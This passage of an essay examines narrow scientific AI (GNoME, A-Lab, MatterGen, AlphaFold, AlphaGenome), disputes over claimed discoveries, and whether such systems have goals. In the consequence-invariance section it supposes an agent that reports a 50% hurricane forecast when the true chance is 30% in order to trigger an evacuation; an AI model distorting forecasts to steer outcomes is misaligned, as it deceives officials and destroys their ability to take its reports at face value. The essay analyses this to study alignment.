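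The "hundreds" are 736 structures that DeepMind found by searching the scientific literature. They are good evidence that GNoME can identify compounds that chemists are able to make, but not that it has been of benefit, because the chemists made them without its help. The search also couldn't find failures, so DeepMind would still have found 736 successes if chemists had tried and failed to make another 5,000 crystals on the list. The other 379,000 or so crystals are mostly untested rather than refuted.

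*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) estimates that chemists could make only 92,310 (17%) of the 554,054 GNoME structures on or very near the convex hull. The estimate comes from machine-learning models, and if these are as optimistic as the ones Schlesinger and colleagues tested, the true share is lower.

### Duplicates and calls for retraction

In December 2025, the chemistry magazine C&EN reported that critics were calling for the retraction of the GNoME paper. The article, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, describes work by Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, whose group identifies crystals by a geometric code. The group found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database, along with 43 triplets and one set of four. It also estimated that more than 10% of the stable structures may be near duplicates of existing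 crystals, often with an atom or two replaced.

The exact duplicates are embarrassing, but removing them would shorten the list by only about 1,300 entries, or 0.3%. The near duplicates matter more, but GNoME's method included replacing one element with another, so whether they undermine the paper depends on how different a crystal must be to count as new.

Kurlin's group has also reported duplicates in databases of experimental crystals. *Duplicate dilemma*, by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, questions the claim that duplicates are flooding these databases, citing ROY, a compound whose structure researchers have determined more than 90 times. *SWORD* (2026), which introduces another method of labelling crystals, classes 46.2% of the ICSD entries it processed as duplicates. But repeat measurements of a known crystal are normal science, and an archive has good reason to keep them. GNoME's list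 is different because DeepMind presented each entry as a discovery.

### A-Lab

Even with a perfect list of stable crystals, chemists would still have to make them. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was built to speed up that work. Its first results appeared alongside GNoME's in November 2023, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The researchers claimed that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

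The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients, and another model suggests a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other models identify the compounds from the X-ray pattern. If the target makes up half the product or less, a planning program uses the results to choose new ingredients and the robots try again, a loop that looks more like agency than anything in AlphaFold.

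The planning program improved the synthesis of one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉. Early recipes produced two intermediate compounds, and turning these into the target released only 0.008 eV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The program found a route through a different intermediate, which left 0.077 eV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after publication, then reviewed it in full with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new.

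Leeman and colleagues argued that A-Lab had misidentified most of its products. An X-ray pattern from a powder is a series of peaks, and different structures can produce nearly the same peaks. To identify a compound, chemists adjust a model of its structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A-Lab automated this procedure, and Leeman and colleagues found many of the fits poor. They also argued that a good fit would not be enough, because researchers who claim a new compound must show that known compounds, or a mixture of them, can't explain the pattern equally well.

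Disorder was a problem for A-Lab too. Its target structures had each element in its own position, but Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which elements share positions. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that many of A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns. She thought the approach deserved high-level publication, but that a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the robots had made.

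Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In January 2026 the team published an *Author Correction*. They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and *Nature*'s reviewers had assessed the results. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The confirmed success rate is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

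In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues therefore give up the claim of discovery but defend most of the syntheses. The two sides still disagree about the syntheses, partly because they judge success differently. Szymanski and colleagues now state that they count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partially disordered version of it. Under that rule, making a disordered compound that chemists already know can count as a success. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) suggests that this happened often. Of 35 compounds that A-Lab reported making, 22 have a disordered relative in the experimental literature, which is close to Leeman and colleagues' two thirds.

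A-Lab's failures may be more informative than its successes. Among targets on or near the hull, the team saw no clear relationship between a crystal's calculated stability and whether the robots could make it. Only 30% of the 353 recipes they tried produced their targets. A-Lab never obtained 17 of its targets. Reactions were too slow for 11 of them, and the team made two of those 11 by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Errors in the DFT calculations probably explain three others. For example, DFT places LaMnO₃, which chemists routinely make, 0.12 eV above the hull, and this makes a rival compound look more stable than it is.

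### MatterGen

GNoME searches for any stable crystal, but most engineers need one with a particular property. MatterGen, which Microsoft published in January 2025, can target a chosen property. It generates crystal structures by diffusion, the method that AlphaFold 3 and GenCast use.

To demonstrate the model, Microsoft's researchers made one of the materials it proposed, TaCr₂O₆, a very hard oxide of tantalum and chromium. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) reports that the oxide's measured bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, was within 20% of the predicted value. This goes further than GNoME because the team tested a property as well as stability.

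The crystal was probably not new, however. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, compared it with a tantalum chromium oxide that chemists reported in 1971 and solved the structure of in 1972. The two have the same structure, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal sites at random. The known oxide has equal amounts of the two metals, while Microsoft reported twice as much chromium as tantalum. When Juelsholt reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data, he found a ratio of 57 to 43, which is closer to the known oxide than to the target. He attributes the difference to the original analysis wrongly assuming that the atoms don't vibrate, though he allows that his own ratio may be off.

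The known oxide was also in the reference data that Microsoft used to check for novelty. The check missed it because MatterGen's proposal had the metals in separate positions. MatterGen did not find a better material either, since the known oxide has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, compared with 169 for Microsoft's sample.

Microsoft's researchers had reported that the metals in their sample were disordered and had acknowledged that disorder is a problem for such models. Nobody seems to have reported the exact 2:1 composition before, so the prediction could still count as new under a generous definition of novelty. Juelsholt's result discredits the demonstration but not everything MatterGen proposes. He could not identify any other known compounds among its public predictions, apart from some iron oxides that Microsoft had already described as likely versions of disordered crystals.

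### How much does AI add to older methods?

Chemists were proposing crystals by computer long before GNoME, so AI deserves credit only for what it adds to earlier methods. Szymanski, first author on the A-Lab paper, and Bartel compared four generative models, including MatterGen, with two simpler methods. One puts random elements into known structures, and the other uses statistics from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) to swap ions in known compounds for similar ones. They tested 500 crystals from each method, none of which were already in the Materials Project.

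Szymanski and Bartel found that ion swapping produced new stable crystals more successfully than any of the generative models they tested, although many of those crystals closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks and, where they had enough training data, at targeting particular properties. Filtering the candidates with machine-learning models that predict stability greatly improved every method. AI's contribution is better established for screening crystals than for inventing them.

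AI still has difficulty predicting unfamiliar structures. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a new type of structure in GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄, which they discovered by growing crystals in the laboratory. When they gave the formula to two AI models, MatterGen and DiffCSP++, neither produced the right structure within the number of attempts allowed, even though it consists of two known units stacked alternately. DFT correctly gave the new structure a lower energy than the one chemists had previously assigned to this family, so a search like GNoME's might have recognised it if a program had proposed it. This is only one family of compounds, but it fits the pattern in which AI mostly finds new compositions for old structures.

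### Materials in use at the end of 2026

None of these studies describes a crystal first proposed by GNoME, A-Lab or MatterGen that is used in a product or is in advanced testing. MatterGen's oxide has a measured property but no stated application. DeepMind lists 528 of GNoME's crystals as potential lithium-ion conductors for batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri doubt the examples in the paper because they contain ions like iodide and telluride, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages.

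Three years is a short time to turn a calculation into a product, and companies may be testing materials without announcing it. But the number of candidates is growing much faster than chemists can test them. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) describes a merged collection of 14.6 million structures, while the ICSD has about 200,000 entries. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, a single robotic laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals, and each one would still need to be tested for possible uses. Schoop told 404 Media that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already discovered, so predicting properties might help more than adding to the list.

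The evidence of benefit is much weaker for materials than for proteins or weather. AlphaFold passed a blind test, and biologists have since used its predictions to make discoveries. Hurricane forecasters compare AI models' forecasts with real storms every season. GNoME has had no comparable test, and the people best placed to use its predictions have been among its strongest critics. In a fair test, developers would name a few hundred crystals and their properties in advance, and independent laboratories would try to make all of them and report the failures as well as the successes.

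In its GNoME project, DeepMind applied similar methods to crystals and produced an enormous number of predictions, but most of the work of turning them into useful materials remains to be done. GNoME therefore gives only weak support to the claim that the success of narrow AI will extend to other fields. AlphaFold and the weather models are enough to show that narrow AI can be beneficial without general agency.

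## Do these systems have goals of their own?

The case for benefit without general agency assumes that AlphaFold and the weather models have no goals of their own. The evidence so far is that they take in data, return a prediction and stop. But a chess program does the same with positions and moves, and it seems natural to describe it as trying to win. Distinguishing these cases requires a clearer account of what having a goal involves.

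### Training objectives and goals

A training objective doesn't have to become the finished system's goal, as Christiano's comparison with evolution suggests. Suppose a model predicts y = w × x, where w is its only parameter. Its training data are the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the training program changes w until the squared error is zero, at w = 2. The trained model then doubles any number it receives. The training objective explains why w is 2, but the model doesn't use that objective when it runs. It can't calculate its error, because it never receives the true value of y.

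AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without access to the true structure. Its software chooses among five predicted structures by their confidence scores. This is a kind of selection, but a high confidence score is not an outcome in the world, and what a biologist will do with the structure does not affect the choice.

Training can produce a system that pursues goals, so we can't tell whether a system has them from its training objective alone. We also have to examine the running system.

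### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging a system by how people can best predict its behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three "stances" for predicting a chess computer. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics to work out what the circuits will do. One taking the design stance relies on knowing how the program works. One taking the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent with certain goals and information, and expects it to do whatever best serves those goals. Dennett thought the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent did better by working out the best move and expecting the computer to play it.

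In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. This test is generous enough that a thermostat passes it to a small degree, and Dennett mentions an electrician who predicted lightning by supposing that it wants the best path to the ground.

The test seems to count everything as having beliefs and desires. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, since we knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

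AlphaFold is more like the lectern than the chess computer. We can usually predict its output by supposing that it wants to return the correct structure, but we do equally well by remembering that DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The two approaches give different predictions when a biologist enters a shortened or mutated protein. A skilled system that wanted the correct structure should respond to the change, but AlphaFold 2 tends to return the structure of the natural protein, as its training would lead us to expect. Saying that it wants to return whatever the PDB would contain is choosing the desire to fit the behaviour, as with the lectern.

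Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then compare the two descriptions using Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) ÷ P(behaviour)

Suppose an object on a grid always takes the shortest route to the same square, wherever it starts. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that the object is an agent, which pursues a goal, or a device, which only maps inputs to outputs. This behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100 if the object is an agent, but 1 in 10,000 if it is a device, because few input-output mappings lead to one square from everywhere. The observer should now be 99% confident that the object is an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau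 and colleagues tested this method only in small grid worlds, so the method is still closer to a definition than to a test someone could run on AlphaFold.

Some researchers doubt that any such test can work. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett accepted part of this. He thought people are free to choose a stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. We can therefore check whether treating AlphaFold as an agent improves our predictions without settling what a goal is.

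### Forecasts that ignore their own consequences

Another approach is to ask whether a system's outputs depend on their effects. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose an AI system built around a "disinterested" predictor. Such a predictor may forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own forecast, but it doesn't choose a forecast to influence them.

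Here is an invented example. A hurricane has a 30% chance of hitting a town, and officials will evacuate if the forecast probability is at least 50%. If the storm hits and nobody has left, 100 people will die. An evacuation would prevent all of these deaths but cause two in road accidents. The expected numbers of deaths are:

- without an evacuation: 0.3 × 100 = 30
- with an evacuation: 2

A disinterested predictor forecasts 30%, whether or not that triggers an evacuation. If its training penalised squared error, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest at q = 0.3. An agent trained to keep deaths low would forecast 50% instead, because that triggers the evacuation and saves 28 lives on average.

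The agent's forecast leads to the better result here, but only because the officials chose a bad threshold. With these numbers, they should evacuate whenever the chance of a hit is above 2%. They can follow that rule only if they can take forecasts at face value, which they can't do once a forecast of 50% sometimes means 30%.

Weather models such as GraphCast behave like the disinterested predictor. Their inputs describe the atmosphere and contain nothing about officials or evacuations, so the forecast can't depend on how people will respond to it. AlphaFold's inputs and training data also contain nothing about what biologists do with its predictions. Because neither system has information about how its outputs affect people, it would be very hard for either to steer them towards an outcome.

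Bengio and colleagues give a formal definition of this property, which they call consequence-invariance. Let σ be a shuffle that exchanges possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, while leaving the past unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if every such shuffle satisfies:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor assigns to statement y in context x. Relabelling equally likely futures changes only the labels in its answers, so it can't favour one of these futures over another.

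Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number z goes up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published probability of an upward move influences which happens. Let b(z) be that probability minus ½. Since up and down are interchangeable, consequence-invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z). A predictor that steered the number to 5 from every starting point would need b to be positive at both 3 and −3, which the equation forbids. But it could still steer the number to 0, by pushing it down from 3 and up from −3. Consequence-invariance therefore rules out many goals but not all, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

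Consequence-invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a predictor that gives every statement the same probability is consequence-invariant. Consequence-invariance is also hard to check from a finished model's behaviour, so Bengio and colleagues require that the training process not reward or select a model based on the effects of releasing its predictions.

AlphaFold and GraphCast seem to meet the requirement that a model not be rewarded for the effects of its predictions, because both learned from fixed archives. AlphaFold trained partly on its own predictions, but DeepMind did not reward it for anything those predictions caused. An agency would break this rule if it kept choosing whichever version of a model had the lowest errors after release. This would be harmless for storm tracks, since a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path. It could matter for forecasts of deaths,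 because a model could do well by causing outcomes that are easy to predict.

Even an honest predictor may have no correct forecast of deaths to give if officials act on the forecast. Suppose they ask for the probability that the hurricane will kill anyone in the town, and they evacuate if it is at least 10%. Any forecast of 10% or more leads to an evacuation, which makes the true probability zero, while any lower forecast leaves people at home, which makes it 30%.

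Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the program around the predictor, and that program must follow explicit rules that people can audit. When any forecast would become inaccurate through its own effects, one option they give is to choose the forecast with the smallest error. Here that is 10%, which is wrong by 10 percentage points, while any lower forecast would be wrong by more than 20. The town would therefore evacuate because of a rule about accuracy, even though the predictor has no preference for evacuation.

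### Narrow systems with more agency

Some narrow systems come much closer to pursuing goals. The table ranks four of them, from least agency to most.

| System | Trained model | Surrounding program | Response to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-binder search | Predicts how well a design fits its target | Changes the design and keeps improvements | None until someone makes the protein |
| Fusion-plasma controller | Turns measurements and targets into coil voltages | Supplies the targets and runs the model | 10,000 times a second |
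| AlphaZero | Rates moves and positions | Searches possible continuations and picks a move | After each of the opponent's moves |
| A-Lab | Proposes recipes and identifies products | Chooses further experiments using earlier results | After each experiment |

A simple search program can design a binder, which is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a protein on a virus. The program starts with a random amino acid sequence and uses a structure predictor like AlphaFold to score how well the resulting protein would fit the target. It then changes one amino acid, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this thousands of times. The predictor works as it would for a biologist studying a single protein, and the program does all the searching. The program selects for a high score rather than actual binding, because it gets no data on whether the protein binds. If someone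 connected it to a laboratory that tested each design, its search would be directed at a real outcome, although the predictor would be unchanged.

The plasma controller acts directly on the world by operating a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Switzerland. Researchers chose the plasma's target shape and current, and wrote a reward function that scored how well the controller achieved them. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator, then ran on the real machine with fixed parameters. Heating the plasma with a beam of particles changed its behaviour considerably, but the controller kept the plasma's shape to within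 about 1.4 cm of the target.

The easiest way to predict the plasma's shape is to look up the target, so the controller passes Dennett's test at least as well as a thermostat does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that research on agency should include thermostats, even if they lack something that fuller agents have. The controller lacks any way to compare alternatives. During training, a second network estimated the future reward from different actions, but Degrave and colleagues did not use that network on the real machine, where the controller only turns each set of measurements into voltages.

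AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, compares alternative moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes its two parts. A neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue and to choose a move. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the network started with random parameters and learned entirely from games AlphaZero played against itself. AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training.

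The complete program selects moves that lead to a win, even though its network was trained to predict the moves played in these games and their results, an objective that sounds as harmless as AlphaFold's. Only part of the program's agency comes from the search. If we switched the search off and always played the network's most probable move, the moves would still tend towards winning, because the network learned from moves that the search had chosen. The fusion controller learned from rewards but runs without search, so the type of training objective is a poor guide to how much agency the finished system has.

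A-Lab, the robotic laboratory for making crystals, ranks highest because it acts in the physical world and changes its plans based on its results. *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis* describes ARROWS³, the algorithm that chooses its follow-up experiments. The algorithm ranks sets of ingredients by their calculated reaction energies. When an experiment fails, it revises the ranking to avoid reactions that use up too much of the available energy. A-Lab also records which pairs of compounds react and skips experiments whose results it can infer. Szymanski and colleagues report that this can reduce the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. A-Lab stops when the target makes up most of the product or no recipes remain. Most of its agency therefore comes from rules that people wrote and can inspect, rather than from its trained models.

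The order of the top two is debatable, because AlphaZero might come first by Dennett's test. Treating AlphaZero as wanting to win is extremely useful to an opponent, while someone who knows A-Lab's ranking rule could predict its next experiment without assuming it has goals.

### Whose intentions produced the benefit?

AlphaFold and the weather models have little or no agency, but people with goals of their own chose the problems, gathered the data and acted on the predictions. Someone could therefore object that these cases only show the benefit of people pursuing their goals with better tools.

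The objection is largely right as a description. GNoME also supports it, because its network makes predictions without pursuing a goal, but few people have turned those predictions into anything useful. AlphaFold still made a difference, since biologists had wanted to predict protein structures for fifty years before it. The objection also doesn't refute the original argument, whose conclusion is only about the machine's intentions.

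As a system makes more of the choices, people have to express more of what they want in a form it can use. A microscope requires no such instructions. AlphaFold requires only a definition of accuracy, because the biologist decides what the structure is for. Degrave and colleagues had to specify more for their controller. Their method has researchers specify "what should be achieved, rather than how", and they also had to add penalties for dangerous conditions, such as excessive coil currents.

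The goal people give a system can leave out part of what they want. A-Lab's makers wanted new compounds, but its stopping rule checked only whether the target seemed to make up most of the product, so the program could meet the rule without making a new compound. Nobody was harmed, but critics later argued that many of the products were disordered versions of known compounds.

### Does intent alignment apply to a system without intentions?

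Read naturally, Christiano's definition doesn't apply to AlphaFold, because the definition separates good aims from bad ones and AlphaFold has no aims.

It makes more sense to say that the definition of intent alignment doesn't apply to AlphaFold than to say that AlphaFold meets or fails it. If AlphaFold met the definition just because it has no aim that conflicts with its operator's, a stone would be intent aligned too. If it failed because it isn't trying to do what its operator wants, it would be in the same category as a system that works against its operator, and would look like evidence that misaligned agents can be beneficial. But if the definition doesn't apply, we can't learn from AlphaFold's record how an agent with bad aims would behave, or how difficult it is to give an agent good ones.

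Intent alignment applies, at least loosely, to AlphaZero, the fusion controller and A-Lab. AlphaZero's operator wants it to win, and it selects moves that lead to a win. This was fairly easy to achieve because the rules of chess define winning exactly and the search covers only moves on the board. The fusion controller's designers could express their aim as a target shape and current, then test the controller in a simulator before using it on a real plasma.

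The premise that these systems have no goals therefore holds for AlphaFold and the weather models, but not for narrow AI in general. A list of successes that includes the fusion controller or A-Lab also shows benefit from systems with goals, though those goals were simple enough for people to write down and check.

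## Why did these problems suit a narrow system, and how many others do?

People have benefited from AlphaFold and AI weather models, neither of which has goals of its own. The extension claim is that similar systems can solve many more valuable problems. Whether they can depends on what made predicting protein structure and weather suitable, and on how many other problems share those features.

### Five conditions for success

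The successes so far have these features in common:

1. The question and the answer always have the same form. Every protein sequence is a string of the same twenty letters, and every structure is a list of coordinates.
2. There is a large, clean record of questions with their correct answers.
3. Researchers agree on how to score an answer, as they do at CASP, the blind test for protein structures.
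4. The same regularities hold outside the training examples. Opposite charges attract in a protein that nobody has studied, just as they do in a familiar one.
5. Experts are ready to use the output. Hurricane forecasters already knew what to do with a better track forecast.

Having experts ready doesn't make a prediction more accurate, but an accurate prediction that nobody can use brings no benefit.

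In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss how Google DeepMind chooses its problems. Hassabis looks for problems with a space of possibilities too large to search by brute force, enough data to learn its structure (or a simulator that can generate more), and a clear objective to minimise or maximise. Among these, he prefers problems whose solution would open up new branches of research.

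Hassabis also requires data and an agreed score. He differs mainly in emphasizing a vast space of possibilities. He estimates that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check one by one. Older methods will struggle with a space that large, which is a reason to want AI but not to expect it to succeed. Hassabis doesn't list regularities as a separate requirement, perhaps because he expects to find them almost everywhere. He suggests that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved or survived over time, and that a neural network could learn the pattern behind it. If he is right, the main obstacles are getting data and agreeing on a score.

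The table applies the five conditions to four problems.

| | Protein structure | Weather | New materials | Drug efficacy in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed form** | Sequence to structure | Weather now to weather six hours later | Crystal to energy, but "useful material" has no fixed form | Diseases, patients and outcomes all vary |
| **Large, clean record** | About 150,000 structures | 39 years, or about 57,000 states six hours apart | Many calculations, few syntheses, hardly any reported failures | Approved drugs act on fewer than 700 proteins |
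| **Agreed score** | Distance from the experimental structure | Comparison with the weather that follows | Agreed for energy, disputed for novelty | Agreed within a trial, but different for each disease |
| **Regularities** | Paired mutations, geometry | The same physics everywhere, though records are harder | Strong for known structures, weaker for new ones | Uncertain |
| **Experts ready** | Biologists | Forecasters | Chemists, but they can test only a few candidates | Doctors and regulators |

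In materials science, some problems suit a narrow system better than others. Predicting whether a crystal is stable meets most of the conditions, and GNoME did this well when judged against other calculations. Finding a crystal that we can make and use meets few of them. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that scarce data and complex synthesis set materials apart from images and language, and that AI will produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

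Drug efficacy is the hardest of the four. To get as many examples of drugs working or failing as AlphaFold had protein structures, a company that tested each drug on 200 patients would need 30 million patients, most of whom would receive a drug that didn't help. Regulators would not allow this, and the results would take years to arrive. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields offer plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Mukunda accepts that AI might improve the success rate of such experiments, but he does not accept that it could remove the wait.

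### What the data cost

DeepMind did not pay for the decades of experiments behind the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which AlphaFold learned from. RCSB PDB, the archive's US data centre, estimates that it would cost more than $23 billion to replicate the contents. An earlier estimate on RCSB PDB's *Impact* page assumes an average of $100,000 per structure. The same assumption gives the newer figure for the 230,000 structures that *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* reports:

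230,000 structures × $100,000 = $23 billion

AlphaFold needed less than this, as Hassabis says about 150,000 structures were "just about enough". Those would cost $15 billion at the same price. A project designed to train AlphaFold could have cost even less, because it would not have paid for repeated structures of the same protein. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* cites a 2009 figure of about $70,000 per structure for structural genomics, in which laboratories determine structures in bulk. At that price, one structure for each of the roughly 100,000 different proteins that experimenters had solved by 2021 would have cost $7 billion.

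The weather record could not be replaced at any price, because nobody can go back and measure the winds of 1985. It exists because agencies kept the observations they had collected for their own forecasts. Without that archive, a developer who started collecting data in 2026 would have to wait until 2065 to have as many years of it as GraphCast was trained on.

AI developers therefore inherited both records from experts who wanted the data for other reasons. Keeping and sharing the data cost much less than producing it. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* puts the total cost of preserving the archive at about 1% of the cost of determining the structures. If scientists in a field already do the experiments but don't share the results, they might be able to create a useful record for a small extra cost. Drug companies' unpublished tests are an obvious candidate, although the companies have commercial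 reasons to keep them private.

### Could researchers build such records on purpose?

Cost alone would not prevent someone from building a comparable dataset. Mukunda reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to make about $760 billion in capital investments this year, and the PDB's replacement cost is about 3% of that. Knowing in advance what to measure, and how much of it, is harder. Hassabis could say that 150,000 structures had been just enough, but only after AlphaFold worked. A funder in 1990 could not have known whether it would take 15,000 or 1.5 million.

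Biologists have nevertheless built large datasets deliberately. ENCODE, a research consortium, set out to map the working parts of the genome, and GTEx measured how active genes are in different human tissues. Both projects were meant to study how cells control their genes, rather than to train a particular AI system, but DeepMind later used their data to train AlphaGenome without doing any new experiments. Other groups are now recording how cells respond when researchers switch genes on or off, in some experiments across much of the genome. Researchers also submitted more than 20,000 new structures to the PDB in 2025, according to RCSB PDB.

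Hassabis's other source of data is a simulator. This works perfectly for chess, because the rules can be programmed exactly and the program can play as many games as it needs. It works less well for crystals. The calculations used to train GNoME are much cheaper than laboratory work, but a network trained on them also learns their errors, such as those caused by ignoring disorder.

### AlphaGenome and the effects of DNA variants

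The five conditions come from known successes, so they need testing on other problems, such as predicting what a change in DNA does. More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people lies outside the parts of DNA that encode proteins. These variants can still cause disease, for instance by making a cell use a gene too much or too little, and there are too many to test in the laboratory.

Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, describe DeepMind's system for this problem. AlphaGenome takes in a stretch of one million DNA letters and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement along it, such as how much RNA a certain tissue makes from each position. To estimate a variant's effect, a program runs the model on the sequence with and without the change. In simplified form:

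predicted effect = f(altered sequence) − f(original sequence)

Here f is the model's prediction. DeepMind trained "teacher" models on experimental measurements from humans and mice. It then trained one "student" model to reproduce the teachers' predictions on sequences with random mutations, which made the student better at predicting the effects of variants. The student takes less than a second per variant.

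AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside models on 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. One test used variants already known to raise or lower a gene's activity. When Avsec and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of predictions of whether activity would rise or fall were correct, AlphaGenome identified 41% of these variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model. Other leads were small. In one test, which measured how well models separate harmful from harmless variants on a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome scored 0.66 and the previous best model scored 0.64.

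AlphaGenome is much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Across 17,675 variants, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 for size alone.

Some leukaemias have a mutation that adds a few letters to the DNA 7,500 letters away from TAL1, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that the mutation would make TAL1 more active, and traced this to a new binding site for a protein called MYB. Laboratory researchers had found the same mechanism years before. The model could recognise the site because short DNA patterns of this kind attract the same protein in many places in the genome.

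DeepMind ran these comparisons itself. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* reports a less favourable independent test on 166 variants. AlphaGenome predicted a significant change of some kind for 62% of the variants that altered activity in the laboratory, but also for 47% of those that didn't. Its predictions of RNA changes were almost unrelated to the measured effects. This experiment used short pieces of DNA outside their normal place in the genome, which may be a poor test of RNA predictions. On a similar kind of experiment, Avsec and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.57 using the model's predictions of how accessible the DNA is.

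AlphaGenome also has difficulty with DNA that controls a gene from more than 100,000 letters away and with differences between tissues. Its developers had not tested it on individual people's whole genomes. It predicts molecular changes, while common diseases also depend on development and environment. AlphaGenome therefore supports the extension claim for predicting molecular measurements, but it is too early to say how much patients will benefit.

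### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists also want to predict how a whole cell responds when they switch a gene on or off, which could help them find drug targets without testing every possibility. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can be paired in about 200 million ways, so the problem easily meets Hassabis's requirement for a vast space. It also has a fixed form, since the input is the genes changed and the output is a list of activity levels.

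Several groups have trained large models on measurements from millions of single cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. It used data from an experiment that had boosted 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The researchers trained the models on all the single changes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half.

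The simplest useful rule adds the two separate effects together:

predicted activity = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − normal activity

Suppose a gene's activity is normally 5.0, rises to 6.0 when researchers boost gene A, and rises to 5.5 when they boost gene B. The rule adds the two increases, so it predicts 6.5 when they boost both. It used none of the data on boosting pairs of genes, yet every deep-learning model tested had a substantially higher error.

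By definition, the additive rule can't predict interactions, where the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a rule that predicted no change from untreated cells.

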